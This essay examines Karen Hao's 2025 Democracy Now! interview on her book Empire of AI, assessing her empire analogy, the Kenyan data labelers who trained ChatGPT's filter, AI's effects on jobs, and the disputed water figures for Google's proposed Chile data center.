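# Karen Hao on Democracy Now! (2025): The "Empire of AI" Interview and Its Claims

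## The interview, the book and the comparison with empire

Penguin Press published *Empire of AI: Dreams and Nightmares in Sam Altman's OpenAI*, by the American journalist Karen Hao, on May 20, 2025. In it, Hao recounts the history of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and of its chief executive, Sam Altman, and argues that OpenAI and its competitors have come to resemble colonial empires. Shortly after publication, she discussed the book on Democracy Now!, a daily non-commercial US news hour hosted by Amy Goodman and Juan González and carried by more than 1,500 television and radio stations.

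Democracy Now! published the conversation in two parts on June 4, 2025. In the broadcast segment, *Empire of AI*, Hao explains her book's title and briefly discusses energy and water, military contracts, a disputed data center in Chile, contract workers in Kenya, and Altman's career. The much longer web exclusive, *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), covers jobs, the founding of OpenAI, the board's failed attempt to fire Altman, Chinese AI, the belief in human-level machines, and the kinds of AI Hao would rather see.

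Goodman later dated the recording to May, but the first days of June fit better, because she says on the tape that Altman testified in the Senate "last month", and he testified on May 8. Democracy Now! re-aired shortened versions as holiday specials on July 4, 2025, January 1, 2026 and July 3, 2026. The January version, Democracy Now!'s *Empire of AI* (2026), omits a sentence about water in Chile that repeated a figure Hao had corrected in her book two weeks before it aired.

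### Hao and her book

Hao studied mechanical engineering at MIT and worked at a technology start-up before she became a reporter. She began covering AI in 2018 for MIT Technology Review, moved to The Wall Street Journal in 2022 to write about Chinese technology from Hong Kong, and later wrote for The Atlantic. She also leads a Pulitzer Center program that trains journalists to cover AI.

In 2019, Hao spent three days inside OpenAI, then a nonprofit in name, for what she describes as the first profile of the company by any journalist. In the profile, published in 2020, Hao wrote that OpenAI was secretive and highly competitive despite preaching transparency and collaboration, and that it disclaimed commercial aims just after taking $1 billion from Microsoft. The company refused to talk to her for the next three years. But many employees had liked the profile, and Hao told Goodman that this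 was why they agreed to speak to her for the book.

Justin Hendrix (2025) says in *Decolonizing the Future*, a podcast interview with Hao for the nonprofit outlet Tech Policy Press, that the book is based on 300 interviews with around 260 people, along with correspondence and documents. About 90 of those people worked or had worked at OpenAI, and another 40 at companies such as Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind. Altman declined to take part.

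The book was well received. In a New York Times review that Hendrix quotes, the law professor Tim Wu called it "a corrective to tech journalism that rarely leaves Silicon Valley." The National Book Critics Circle (2026) gave it the nonfiction award on March 26, and it won the New York Public Library's Helen Bernstein award for journalism in April. The critics' committee praised Hao for showing how altruistic ideas turned into a quest for dominance that relied on exploited labor. That praise concerns her reporting on OpenAI and its workers and leaves open how well the comparison with empire holds.

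### How Hao says companies build AI

Goodman suspected that many of her viewers were Luddites and asked Hao to explain from the beginning. Hao's explanation, which runs across both parts of the interview, starts with neural networks, a type of software she describes as a massive statistical engine for finding patterns in data. To train a network, a computer works through many examples and gradually adjusts the network's internal numbers until they capture what the examples have in common. A network trained on hospital scans can learn what a cancer looks like. One trained on English text learns syntax, structure and common figures of speech, and can then put together new sentences, which is what ChatGPT does.

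Training on more data takes more computation, and Hao sees the current scale as a break with the past. She says researchers once trained a model on a powerful laptop with perhaps one chip, while rich university laboratories used a dozen or so and Google maybe a couple of hundred. Now, she says, a single model can take hundreds of thousands of chips and close to the whole English-language internet. The chips sit in data centers, which need electricity and cooling, often with water.

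Hao calls this approach "scale-at-all-costs" and says repeatedly that she is criticizing it, not AI in general. She speaks warmly of small models trained on selected data for a single job. The comparison with empire therefore applies to a strategy that she credits OpenAI with introducing and that the rest of the industry then copied.

### What the companies take, and by what right

Hao uses "empire" to mean a company that gains wealth and power by taking resources and labor from people who have little say. On Democracy Now! she talks mostly about what these companies take. Goodman reads out a list from the book: the work of artists and writers, countless people's online posts, and the land, energy and water for data centers. Hao adds labor, describing Kenyan contractors who sorted violent and sexual text for OpenAI for a few dollars an hour. The company's researchers, who also contributed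 to the models, received pay packages worth millions. She calls this "the logic of empire" and can find no principle behind the difference except that the researchers are in Silicon Valley.

Hao says little in the broadcast about why a company would think itself entitled to all this. She answers more fully in her conversation with Hendrix, which Tech Policy Press had published on May 23. Empires, she says there, rest on the belief that one group is superior, by God's will or by nature, and may therefore rule over others. Colonizers also believed they had a mission to civilize their subjects and open the way to heaven. The counterpart in AI is the promise of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI says it wants AGI to benefit all of humanity.

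The last part of the justification is rivalry. The British claimed to be better than the Dutch, and the French better than the British, so each argued that it had to grow strong to keep a worse empire from winning. In Hao's account, OpenAI presented itself as the good alternative to Google and its laboratory DeepMind, then used the need to stay ahead to justify ever larger models and data centers. A trace of this argument appears in the web exclusive, where Hao describes OpenAI's program to install its hardware and software in other countries. The company presents the program as a way to spread democratic AI before China can spread the authoritarian kind.

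Hao's comparison with empire grew out of reporting she began in 2019, on cases such as facial recognition companies in South Africa. Critics had shown that the companies' products did worse on dark skin, and the companies responded by collecting large numbers of Black faces there. In the series of articles that followed, on "AI colonialism", she applied the comparison to the industry as a whole. The book treats each company as a separate empire and puts the rivalry between them at the center.

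She also gave Hendrix a historical precedent, the British East India Company. The company came to India to trade and gained economic and then political leverage, until it could do what it liked and leave others to bear the consequences. The Crown supported it throughout and finally took over its territory. Hao thinks Silicon Valley and the US government are now in a similar alliance, each using the other to expand. On Democracy Now! she left out the company and mentioned only the present-day alliance, in a brief reply to González's question about military contracts.

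### The loss of agency

Near the end of the web exclusive, Goodman asks what shocked Hao most. Hao says she had planned to write about separate harms at different points in the AI supply chain, such as labor exploitation and environmental damage. By the end of her reporting, she saw one harm common to all of them. Artists who had lost control of their work and Chileans who feared for their water both told her they felt they could no longer determine their own future. She argues that democracy cannot survive if most of the world comes to feel this way.

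This argument is thin because Hao was asking people already in conflict with AI companies, and their agreement is weak evidence of what the majority of the world thinks. She makes a better argument elsewhere in the interview. AI companies need data, land, energy and water, and they need schools, hospitals and government offices to use their products. All of these already belong to someone, so the public has many chances to refuse or set terms. Companies can take those chances away by acting in secret. Hao's example is Meta, which entered New Mexico through a shell company called Greater Kudu LLC and, she says, revealed itself only after the deal had closed and residents could do nothing about it.

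Hao herself points out that the people in her examples fought back. Artists sued, Kenyan workers organized, and residents near Santiago delayed a Google data center for years. Hao returned to the program in May 2026 for Democracy Now!'s *AI Resist List* and said that protests had stalled more than $100 billion of US data centers in 2025. These cases seem closer to a very unequal contest than to a complete loss of agency. People's chances depend heavily on whether they hear about a project in time to fight it, so the New Mexico case supports her better than the shared feeling does.

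### Does the comparison hold?

Hao limits the comparison in the passage that Goodman reads on air, where she writes that the AI companies "are not engaged in the same overt violence and brutality" as colonial powers. This is a substantial concession, because colonial subjects often could not refuse terms that soldiers enforced. Where there are no soldiers, one has to show in each case what else prevents a refusal, such as poverty, secrecy or a weak local government. Hao offers such explanations, but they differ from Kenya to Chile to New Mexico, and it isn't obvious that the word "empire" should cover them all.

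A second objection is that some of these arrangements may simply be trades. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, the blogger Andy Masley (2025) criticizes a chapter in which Hao describes colonial torture and plunder and then presents data centers as a continuation of them. Masley suggests that a country that admits a data center may be giving up some water to get more taxable industry. He thinks the chapter's central story is false if that is the case and nobody's access to water suffers.

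Hao replied under Masley's post that most of his critiques came from philosophical differences, and that she had stated her own position openly in the book. This seems fair on the question of trade, since two people could agree on all the water and money figures and still disagree about whether a national government can consent on behalf of a neighborhood that gets nothing in return. The residents near Santiago believed they were in that position because the project's papers said Google would pay its taxes where its offices were registered. But as Masley answered at the time, the reply doesn't address errors in arithmetic. In December 2025, Hao corrected a comparison of water use that was off by a factor of a thousand. Masley commended her for the correction, though he kept some of his background disagreements.

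More sympathetic readers have criticized the historical side of the analogy. In *Too early to tell*, a mixed review, Tibor Dessewffy most admires the book's history of OpenAI. He finds four elements in Hao's idea of empire: a justifying ideology, the appropriation of resources, the exploitation of labor, and control over knowledge, since the companies employ so many of the researchers on whom the public relies to understand AI. He complains that she doesn't develop the analogy. Her one explicit parallel, with the East India Company, is only sketched, so a reader cannot tell whether this is a new form of empire or familiar digital capitalism under a more dramatic name. He adds that the AI industry did not create the unequal world it entered. For a Venezuelan living through hyperinflation, data work meant vulnerability but also limited but real control over life.

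The East India Company is an awkward precedent for AI companies. It was founded in 1600 and was mainly a trading company for its first century and a half. Its territorial rule lasted from about 1757 until the Crown took over in 1858, roughly a century rather than the couple of hundred years that Hao told Hendrix it ruled the subcontinent. During that century it commanded its own army and collected taxes in Bengal, and AI companies do neither. They may resemble the company in its trading years, but in that case the rest of the comparison is a prediction about what they will become.

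The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, an essay on the wider fashion for calling technology companies empires, describes Hao's book as "tremendously insightful" but doubts that the word "empire" adds much to the analysis. It argues that actual empires tried to rule cheaply through local middlemen who profited from the arrangement, and that they traded as well as plundered, rather than exercising the total, centralized domination many critics imagine. It adds that today's users are not simply colonized, because they get real pleasure from their devices and more than half of Americans have a stake in the big technology companies through shares, pensions or retirement accounts. This is a good objection to treating every internet user as a colonial subject, but it has much less force for a Kenyan contractor or a household outside Santiago, who are unlikely to have such a stake.

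I think the comparison holds in a narrower sense than the title suggests, though not a trivial one. A few companies can impose burdens on people far away who had no part in the decision, and can point to a universal mission when someone objects.

### The ban on state AI laws

The interview came just after the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill, with a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Hao said on the broadcast that the provision would write Silicon Valley's impunity into law. In the web exclusive she connected it with Altman, who had recently told the Senate that the industry needed light regulation and could not cope with 50 different sets of state rules. She said it was "not a coincidence" that the provision appeared soon afterwards. She also said that she had not reported on how it got into the bill, so her case for a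 connection rests on the timing and on senators who repeated Altman's reasoning.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, a heavy defeat for companies that Hao had compared on air to an apex predator. Trump signed the bill without it on July 4, the day the interview was first re-aired.

The White House then turned to an executive order, which Trump signed in December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some federal broadband money. Introducing the January 2026 re-airing, Goodman said Trump had signed the order to bar states and local governments from making their own AI rules. That overstates its power, because a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order.

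In May 2026 Trump abruptly canceled the signing of a different order, which would have regulated AI at the federal level. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had reportedly warned him against it. Hao, back on Democracy Now! the next day, took this as proof that technology billionaires had fused with the state and were overriding a public that largely wanted regulation. The episode fits her account of the alliance much better than the Senate vote does. Congress has not settled the matter. *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter Transformer, reports that as of December 4, 2026, the three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI were still not law, and that none of them would override stronger state laws.

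## Kenyan data workers and the threat to other jobs

The workers Hao talks about most on Democracy Now! are Kenyans who read violent and sexual text so that ChatGPT would not produce it. Their job was a form of data annotation, in which people sort and label material for training AI systems. Much annotation is harmless and dull. Before OpenAI's project, some of them had marked cars, trees and traffic signs in pictures of streets.

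### How the workers taught the filter

OpenAI trained its early text generators on hundreds of billions of words from the internet, and the models reproduced the racism and violence in that text. Nobody could clean so much text by hand, so OpenAI decided to build a second AI system to check the first one's output and block the worst of it before users saw it. To train such a filter, people first have to label thousands of passages as hate speech, sexual abuse and so on, so that it can learn to recognize each category.

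*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for TIME (Perrigo, 2023), reports that OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama in November 2021. Sama is an outsourcing company with headquarters in San Francisco and an office in Nairobi. Hao mentions several intermediary firms in the interview, but Perrigo identified only Sama and could not establish whether there were others.

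Some of the passages came from the darkest parts of the web, and OpenAI's own models generated others, as Hao had already reported in The Wall Street Journal's *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), a podcast episode based on her interviews in Nairobi. Workers read each passage and chose a category, then often a subcategory, such as incest within sexual content. One worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence if the victim later seemed to respond willingly, and the documents Perrigo saw contain no answer.

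### What they earned

Perrigo, drawing on payslips and interviews, reported that junior labelers earned between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, including a bonus of about $70 a month for handling explicit material. Senior workers who checked the labels could earn up to $2. Sama gave a higher range, $1.46 to $3.74, but would not say which jobs paid near the top of it. Hao reported almost the same range in 2023. Richard Mathenge, who led one of the teams, said in TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT* that he and his colleagues earned about $1 an hour, and sometimes less.

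OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. Sama said this also had to cover its premises, benefits and supervisors, and that it set wages using a recognized living-wage formula. OpenAI said it had not known how little of the fee reached the workers. The project had around three dozen workers by Perrigo's account and about 50 by Hao's.

"A few bucks an hour" accurately describes the senior staff's pay and somewhat overstates everyone else's. Hao's qualifier, "if at all", does not fit this project, since none of these reports describes Sama withholding wages, but it does fit complaints about other firms. In Rojas's *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, a late 2025 report for the news agency AFP, Kenyan labelers accuse the platform Remotasks of cutting off their accounts in March 2024 without paying what it owed them. Its parent company, Scale AI, says it paid for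 all completed work and closed accounts only for breaches of its rules.

### What the work did to them

All four Sama employees whom Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. Alex Kairu, who labeled violent text, told Hao that he had nightmares, became afraid of people, and asked his brother to stay with him before he slept. Mophat Okinyi worked on sexual content, including content about child abuse, and could no longer bear to be close to his stepdaughter. One evening he came home to find that his wife and stepdaughter had left with all their things.

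Sama disputes much of the background to these accounts. It said workers had to label 70 passages in a nine-hour shift, while three employees told Perrigo the number was 150 to 250. In the Guardian article *It's destroyed me completely*, Okinyi told Rowe (2023) it was as high as 700. Sama also said that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups, but workers described rare sessions with counselors who asked how their day had been. OpenAI said it set no productivity targets and had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty.

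Hao's phrase about workers who "have their lives destroyed" is close to how Okinyi and Mathenge describe themselves, though both also say they are proud of having made ChatGPT safer. It is harder to know how well the phrase describes the rest of the team, because the accounts come from a handful of people, and Okinyi appears in three of these reports. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that a psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 Facebook moderators whom Sama had employed in the same city. They had looked at images and video as well as text, and they were suing at the time, so OpenAI's labelers may not have had the same rate of illness. But the diagnoses make the individual accounts easier to believe.

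### Does anything justify the pay gap?

Hao finds no principled reason for the gap between this pay and the millions OpenAI's researchers received. An economist would probably answer that wages depend on how many people can do a job and what else they could earn. Few people can do research at OpenAI's level, and rival companies bid for them. Nairobi has many educated English speakers and too few jobs, which Hao herself gave in 2023 as the reason for choosing Kenya. On this view, people would not have taken the jobs unless the jobs made them better off. Mathenge, a graduate who started at Sama during the pandemic, called finding work at all a blessing.

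The way the project ended partly supports this reply. In early 2022 Sama canceled its work for OpenAI eight months ahead of schedule. Sama said OpenAI had asked it to collect images in illegal categories, which OpenAI called a miscommunication. Employees said managers had blamed bad press about Sama's work for Facebook. When managers said they wanted to spare staff disturbing material, workers replied that the work was how they provided for their families. Most moved to projects without the monthly bonus, and others lost their jobs.

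It is less clear whether the pay was good by local standards. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, more than most of the junior labelers took home, although their figure is after tax and minimum wages are usually stated before tax. Coda Story describes another Kenyan data worker who earned about a dollar an hour, which was a step up for that worker but still low for Kenya. Sama, when it was called Samasource, used to say that its workers' incomes rose fourfold after four years. Vota (2026) questions that claim in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*.

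A more serious weakness of the reply is that it relies on workers having agreed to the trade, and the former labelers say that nobody properly warned them what they would be reading. The passages grew longer and more disturbing after the workers had started, and at first they didn't know that OpenAI was the client. Lower wages in Nairobi also don't make psychological injury there any milder.

Better pay was also affordable. OpenAI valued the contracts at about $150,000, enough for 12,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. Giving every worker another $10 an hour would have cost around $120,000, or roughly an eighth of a single million-dollar pay package. Local wages explain why nobody had to pay this, but they don't show that asking for it would have been unreasonable.

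Hao doesn't say what a fair wage would be. Equal pay with the researchers seems an implausible demand, and a high enough price might have sent the work elsewhere. A narrower demand for a full warning, a real right to stop, and treatment for anyone the work harmed would address most of what the workers describe. OpenAI says it thought Sama already offered counseling and a right to refuse tasks, so the disagreement on these points is less about principle than about who should have checked that Sama provided them.

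### Unions, lawsuits and the end of Sama

By July 2023 Okinyi and his colleagues had helped found a union with more than 150 members from several companies. Four former labelers also petitioned the Kenyan parliament to regulate this kind of outsourcing and to recognize exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard. More than two years later, Rojas found that Kenya still had no law on annotation work. By then the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi had 800 members and was drafting a code of conduct covering employment contracts, rest breaks and psychological support.

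The conditions they wanted to change outlasted the OpenAI project. 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* describes Michael Geoffrey Asia, who annotated pornography for eight hours a day and then worked a second job writing the messages of supposed AI sex bots. According to a 2025 study by the labor rights group Equidem, summarized in Ankers Brailsford's *Outsourced, traumatised and uncredited*, workers are afraid to complain because companies end contracts with little reason and platforms blacklist people. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators*, moderators said that automated scoring could cost them their bonuses even when the material was ambiguous.

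The range of pay for data work has widened. Rojas found a Scale AI subsidiary offering $30 to $50 an hour to experts in subjects such as biology, while Remotasks paid about one cent for tasks that could take hours. Anthropic told her that it requires data labelers to be paid at least $16 an hour. Data workers in rich countries can also have insecure jobs. GlobalLogic, a US contractor that helps train Google's Gemini, dismissed almost 250 people in September 2025 after several had complained about pay and conditions.

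The largest dispute in Nairobi now concerns Meta. Sama stopped moderating Facebook in 2023 but still did AI work for the company. In April, Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that Meta had ended the contract and Sama had announced 1,108 layoffs. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, and Sama said it paid living wages and provided counseling. A former employee told Tech Policy Press that staff had worked entirely in Meta's software and that Sama only tracked their time.

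The lawsuits depend on whether Meta owes anything to people it never formally employed. Thirty former moderators are suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). In November 2026 a human rights group, the Oversight Lab, called for compensation and tighter regulation (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*). Sama may not be able to pay, since TIME (2026) reported on November 9 that the company was liquidating. If former workers can claim only against Sama, they could win in court and still receive very little.

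### Replacing workers or assisting them

Hao also worries about people whose work AI might take over. She points out on Democracy Now! that OpenAI defines AGI in terms of outperforming humans at economically valuable work. Since people are paid for that work, she says, the company has openly set out to automate jobs away. This seems a reasonable reading of OpenAI's aim, since the definition describes highly autonomous systems rather than assistants. The definition is weaker evidence that jobs will disappear, because a machine can outperform someone at a task and still cost more, or create demand for other work.

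She then argues that nothing forces companies in this direction. Her source is *Power and Progress* (2023), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that people with power choose what a technology is for and can steer it toward making workers more useful. Hao goes further than the book when she says that all technological revolutions have taken the labor-replacing path. Acemoglu and Johnson describe the decades after the Second World War as a time when new machines also created new tasks and wages rose widely. That history supports her argument that companies have a choice, because it shows that technology has taken another path before.

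Her main example is medicine, where she says studies suggest that patients do better when AI assists doctors than when it replaces them. Some good evidence supports the idea that assistance helps. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 105,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists using AI detected 29% more cancers than two radiologists reading each scan without it. Using AI also cut the number of readings by 44%, mostly because one radiologist rather than two read low-risk scans. So a tool that assists doctors can still reduce how many a hospital needs.

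AI assistance helped less in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. The physicians apparently made poor use of advice that was better than their own judgment.

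Microsoft's study in *Science*, which the company describes in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), instead compared an AI system with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which each could ask questions and order tests. The AI was right on 83% of very hard cases and the physicians on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The physicians had reference materials but no AI, so the study doesn't show how a doctor assisted by AI would compare. Simulated cases also leave out the examination and care of an actual patient. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume, as Hao does, that keeping the doctor in charge always gives the better diagnosis.

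Altman has long favored a universal basic income if jobs disappear, and a nonprofit he backed has tested cash payments. Hao objects that companies would then run the safety net in place of elected governments. That is a good objection to payments from OpenAI, but not to a basic income that a government funds through taxes.

### Jobs and the economy since the interview

In 2025 Hao thought that AI could not really replace most workers, but that executives believed it could and were laying people off. She added that the career ladder was already breaking because firms no longer saw a need for interns and entry-level staff.

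Strong evidence for the second point appeared that August. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records from ADP to track millions of US workers. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, after controlling for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. The losses were concentrated where people mostly used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, a distinction very close to Hao's.

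Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found much less cause for alarm in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their time, but the researchers found no effect on pay or hours and could rule out an average change of more than 1%. The Danish and American findings can both be true, since an average across all ages can hide a loss among the youngest, and Danish employers may behave differently from American ones. Both datasets also end before AI systems could do long tasks by themselves, the Danish in 2024 and the American in mid-2025.

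Neither study can show whether employers cut jobs because AI did the work or because they expected it to. But Hao's view of what AI can do is outdated. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), the evaluator METR measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For software tasks, this was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set. A job is more than a series of well-defined tasks, so this doesn't prove that AI can replace a given employee, but mistaken belief alone no longer explains executives' interest in AI.

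She also called AI's economic impact so far "middling", which was defensible at the time. Companies have since bought much more AI. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The company still made an operating loss. Four such quarters would equal only about 0.2% of annual US economic output, so revenue can grow twelvefold while barely affecting national figures.

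Productivity has not surged yet. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). The division of income looks more like what Hao feared. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, and 2026 may become the first year since records began in 1929 in which they fall below half, according to the International Business Times article *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). But labor's share was falling well before ChatGPT, and if companies were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be rising faster.

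## The Google data center in Chile and the figures on water and energy

Hao's main example of a company taking natural resources is a data center that Google planned in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people in greater Santiago. On Democracy Now! she said Google had proposed to use a thousand times as much fresh water as the community used in a year. The correct ratio is about one to one, and even that assumes Google would have drawn the maximum all year. The rest of her story is more accurate, although she left out an important part.

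### What happened in Cerrillos

Hao said that Chile privatized most public resources, including water, under its dictatorship, and that this community was an exception. Its water comes from SMAPA, a public service that the neighboring municipality of Maipú runs for about 650,000 people.

In 2019 Google applied for environmental approval to build two data center buildings on 23 hectares, with cooling towers that would use water. Members of MOSACAT, a local activist group, read all 347 pages of the application and found that the site could use 169 liters of water a second. They knocked on doors and handed out flyers. Like Hao, who sees the conflict in colonial terms, García Domínguez (2025) studies MOSACAT from a "decolonial" perspective in *Los centros de datos como centros de conflictos*.

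A regional commission approved the project on February 24, 2020. *Gobernanza y paradigma de los data centers* (Montes Cáceres, 2024) reports that 14 residents and the municipality of Cerrillos separately asked the commission in April to annul its approval, that it refused in October, and that they went to court in December. According to Hao, the protests also reached Google's headquarters in California, which sent representatives who spoke only English. The Chilean government later set up roundtables where residents, companies and officials could discuss how data centers might benefit the places that host them.

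In February 2022 Google proposed to cool the servers with air instead, which would have ended its need for groundwater. According to Climate Case Chart, a database of climate lawsuits, the municipality and 13 of the 14 residents then dropped their cases. The last resident continued, and on February 26, 2024, the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), an environmental court in Santiago, annulled part of the approval. The judges found that the assessment of the original design had not ruled out serious effects on the aquifer, and ordered a new assessment that took climate change into account. That September the local newspaper La Batalla reported that Google had given up the design approved in 2020.

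On air, Hao said that the activists had blocked the project for four to five years and that their fight was not over. If anything, this understates what they achieved, because Google had already dropped the original plan. She didn't mention the switch to air cooling, so a viewer would have assumed that Google still wanted the water in 2025, although the company had offered to do without it three years earlier.

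She also said that residents saw no checks on how much water Google could extract. This was exaggerated but had some basis, because Chile's water authority had set some conditions, which the court ruled could not replace a proper assessment. She was also imprecise about the source of the water. Google planned to pump from three wells for which it held water rights, not to take water from the public mains. Pumping could still have hurt the public supply if it depended on the same groundwater as the wells.

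### The thousandfold error

The comparison in Hao's book starts from the flow of 169 liters a second in Google's application, which comes to 5,329,584,000 liters over a year. For residents' water use, Hao relied on SMAPA's answer to a freedom of information request, which gave 5,097,946 liters for Cerrillos in 2019. The first figure is about 1,045 times the second, so the book said "more than one thousand times".

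The second figure is too low to be right. Divided among the 88,000 residents, it comes to 58 liters a year each, or about 0.16 liters a day for all uses, while people need at least two liters a day just to drink. SMAPA had given the amount in cubic meters, each of which is 1,000 liters. In the correct unit, the figure comes to about 159 liters a day per resident, which is an ordinary amount, and the ratio falls to 1.045.

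Masley found the error in November 2025, six months after publication. As a second check, he used a public study of SMAPA's whole network, which put its consumption at about 54 million cubic meters in 2019. Cerrillos accounts for roughly a tenth of that, or about 5.4 million cubic meters, which is close to the number that was supposedly in liters.

Hao had been suspicious of the figure herself. In her reply to Masley, she said that before publication she had asked a Chilean colleague to check the units with SMAPA, which never answered. She used the number after Chilean journalists and organizations who had followed the dispute confirmed it. But they may well have relied on the same document, and a simple calculation would have settled the matter.

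Hao (2025) published a correction on her website on December 17 and took full responsibility. The book's new sentence says that the data center "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". This is still a striking claim about a single facility, as WIRED noted in its article on the mistake.

The June 2025 transcript on the Democracy Now! site includes the thousandfold claim without a correction. The transcript of the January 1, 2026 re-airing omits it. Hao says that Google chose this community for its data center, and Goodman replies, "And it would be free," but "it" no longer refers to anything. That page doesn't mention a correction or a cut. The program shortened the interview in many other places, so the transcript alone doesn't show why it cut this sentence.

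### How much water would Google really have used?

Masley still objected to the corrected comparison. He argued that companies request enough water for the worst case, with every server running on the hottest days, and then use much less. He cited a group of Google data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, which used about 275 million gallons in a year, roughly a fifth of a similar limit. He therefore expected the Chilean site to use about a million gallons a day. Comparing this with SMAPA's whole network rather than with Cerrillos, he concluded that the data center would have raised demand by 3%.

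His arithmetic also contains an error, which worked against his own argument. A million gallons a day is about 1.38 billion liters a year, not the 1.77 billion he gives, so the increase would be 2.6%. Exactly a fifth of the limit would be 2%.

| Assumed use | Liters a year | Compared with homes in Cerrillos | Compared with SMAPA's whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted maximum (Hao) | 5.33 billion | 105% | 9.8% |
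| A million gallons a day (Masley) | 1.38 billion | 27% | 2.6% |
| A strict fifth of the maximum | 1.07 billion | 21% | 2.0% |

Hao gave two reasons for keeping the maximum. The first is that there is no scientific consensus on how much to discount it, so any choice would be speculation. The second is that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in the Spanish region of Aragon, where it sought 48% more for three existing data centers. Amazon's request is a good reply to Masley's claim that no data center regularly uses its full allowance, since the company would have little reason to ask for more if its sites never came near their limits.

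Her first reason is weaker. Uncertainty about how much to discount the maximum is a reason to give a range, and "could use" will leave many readers thinking Google expected to use the maximum. Evidence also suggests that the maximum would have been unusually high for a Google data center. At 169 liters a second, the site would have used about 3.9 million gallons a day. The Google data center that used the most water in 2024, in Iowa, used about 2.7 million a day, according to WIRED, and most of the others used far less. Masley's estimate of a fifth could easily be too low, since it comes from one place with a different climate, but the site seems unlikely to have used the maximum all year.

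The choice of comparison matters even more than the discount. Masley's choice makes sense if the question is whether a large city's water network could meet the demand. But the residents were worried about a particular aquifer, about a decade into a drought. Neither percentage shows how much water that aquifer could provide without harm, a question the court found nobody had properly answered.

Hao's book also covers a Google project in Uruguay, where the environment ministry refused to release the water figures until a researcher sued and won in March 2023. Google planned to take two million gallons a day from the drinking water supply, which is about 1.5% of what the network around Montevideo delivers, or 0.3% after Masley's discount. Google later switched to a waterless cooling system and cut the project to a third of its original size. Masley is right that the book gives readers little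 sense of scale, but nobody outside the government and the company could have worked out the scale while the numbers were secret, which supports Hao's argument about secrecy.

### Water withdrawn and water consumed

Hao's second correction concerned AI's water use worldwide. Her book had said that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, had given that estimate for withdrawal, which is all the water taken from a source. They estimated consumption, the part that does not go back, mostly because it evaporates, at 100 to 158 billion gallons, about 9% of withdrawals.

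The gap is large because the estimate includes the power plants that supply the data centers. Many plants take water from a river to cool their equipment and return most of it. Little of this is drinking water, although Hao's original paragraph stressed that data centers often need water clean enough to drink. Masley calculates that about 3% of the total would be drinking water used in the data centers themselves.

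The new text replaces "consume" with "use", describes the water as predominantly fresh, and explains that part of it goes to generating electricity. Whether to count the water used by power plants at all is still an open question. Jonathan Koomey, a computing researcher who has studied data centers' water use, told WIRED that he increasingly thinks it should not be counted, because people rarely count it for other industries.

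The correction has since been exaggerated. *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Masley, 2026), is introduced as an explanation of why a bestselling book overestimated "AI's water use" a thousandfold. The thousandfold error concerned one proposed data center. Hao's worldwide figure was about eleven times too high as a measure of consumption and correct as a measure of withdrawal.

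### Her other claims about water and energy

Hao overstated the case on air when she said that data centers can use only fresh water, because anything else corrodes the equipment or encourages bacteria. Many companies do use drinking water for these reasons, but WIRED reports that Amazon, Meta and Apple increasingly use treated wastewater. Google's revised plan for Cerrillos needed no groundwater for cooling. However, cooling with air instead of water generally takes more electricity, and generating it may cause more pollution or use water somewhere else.

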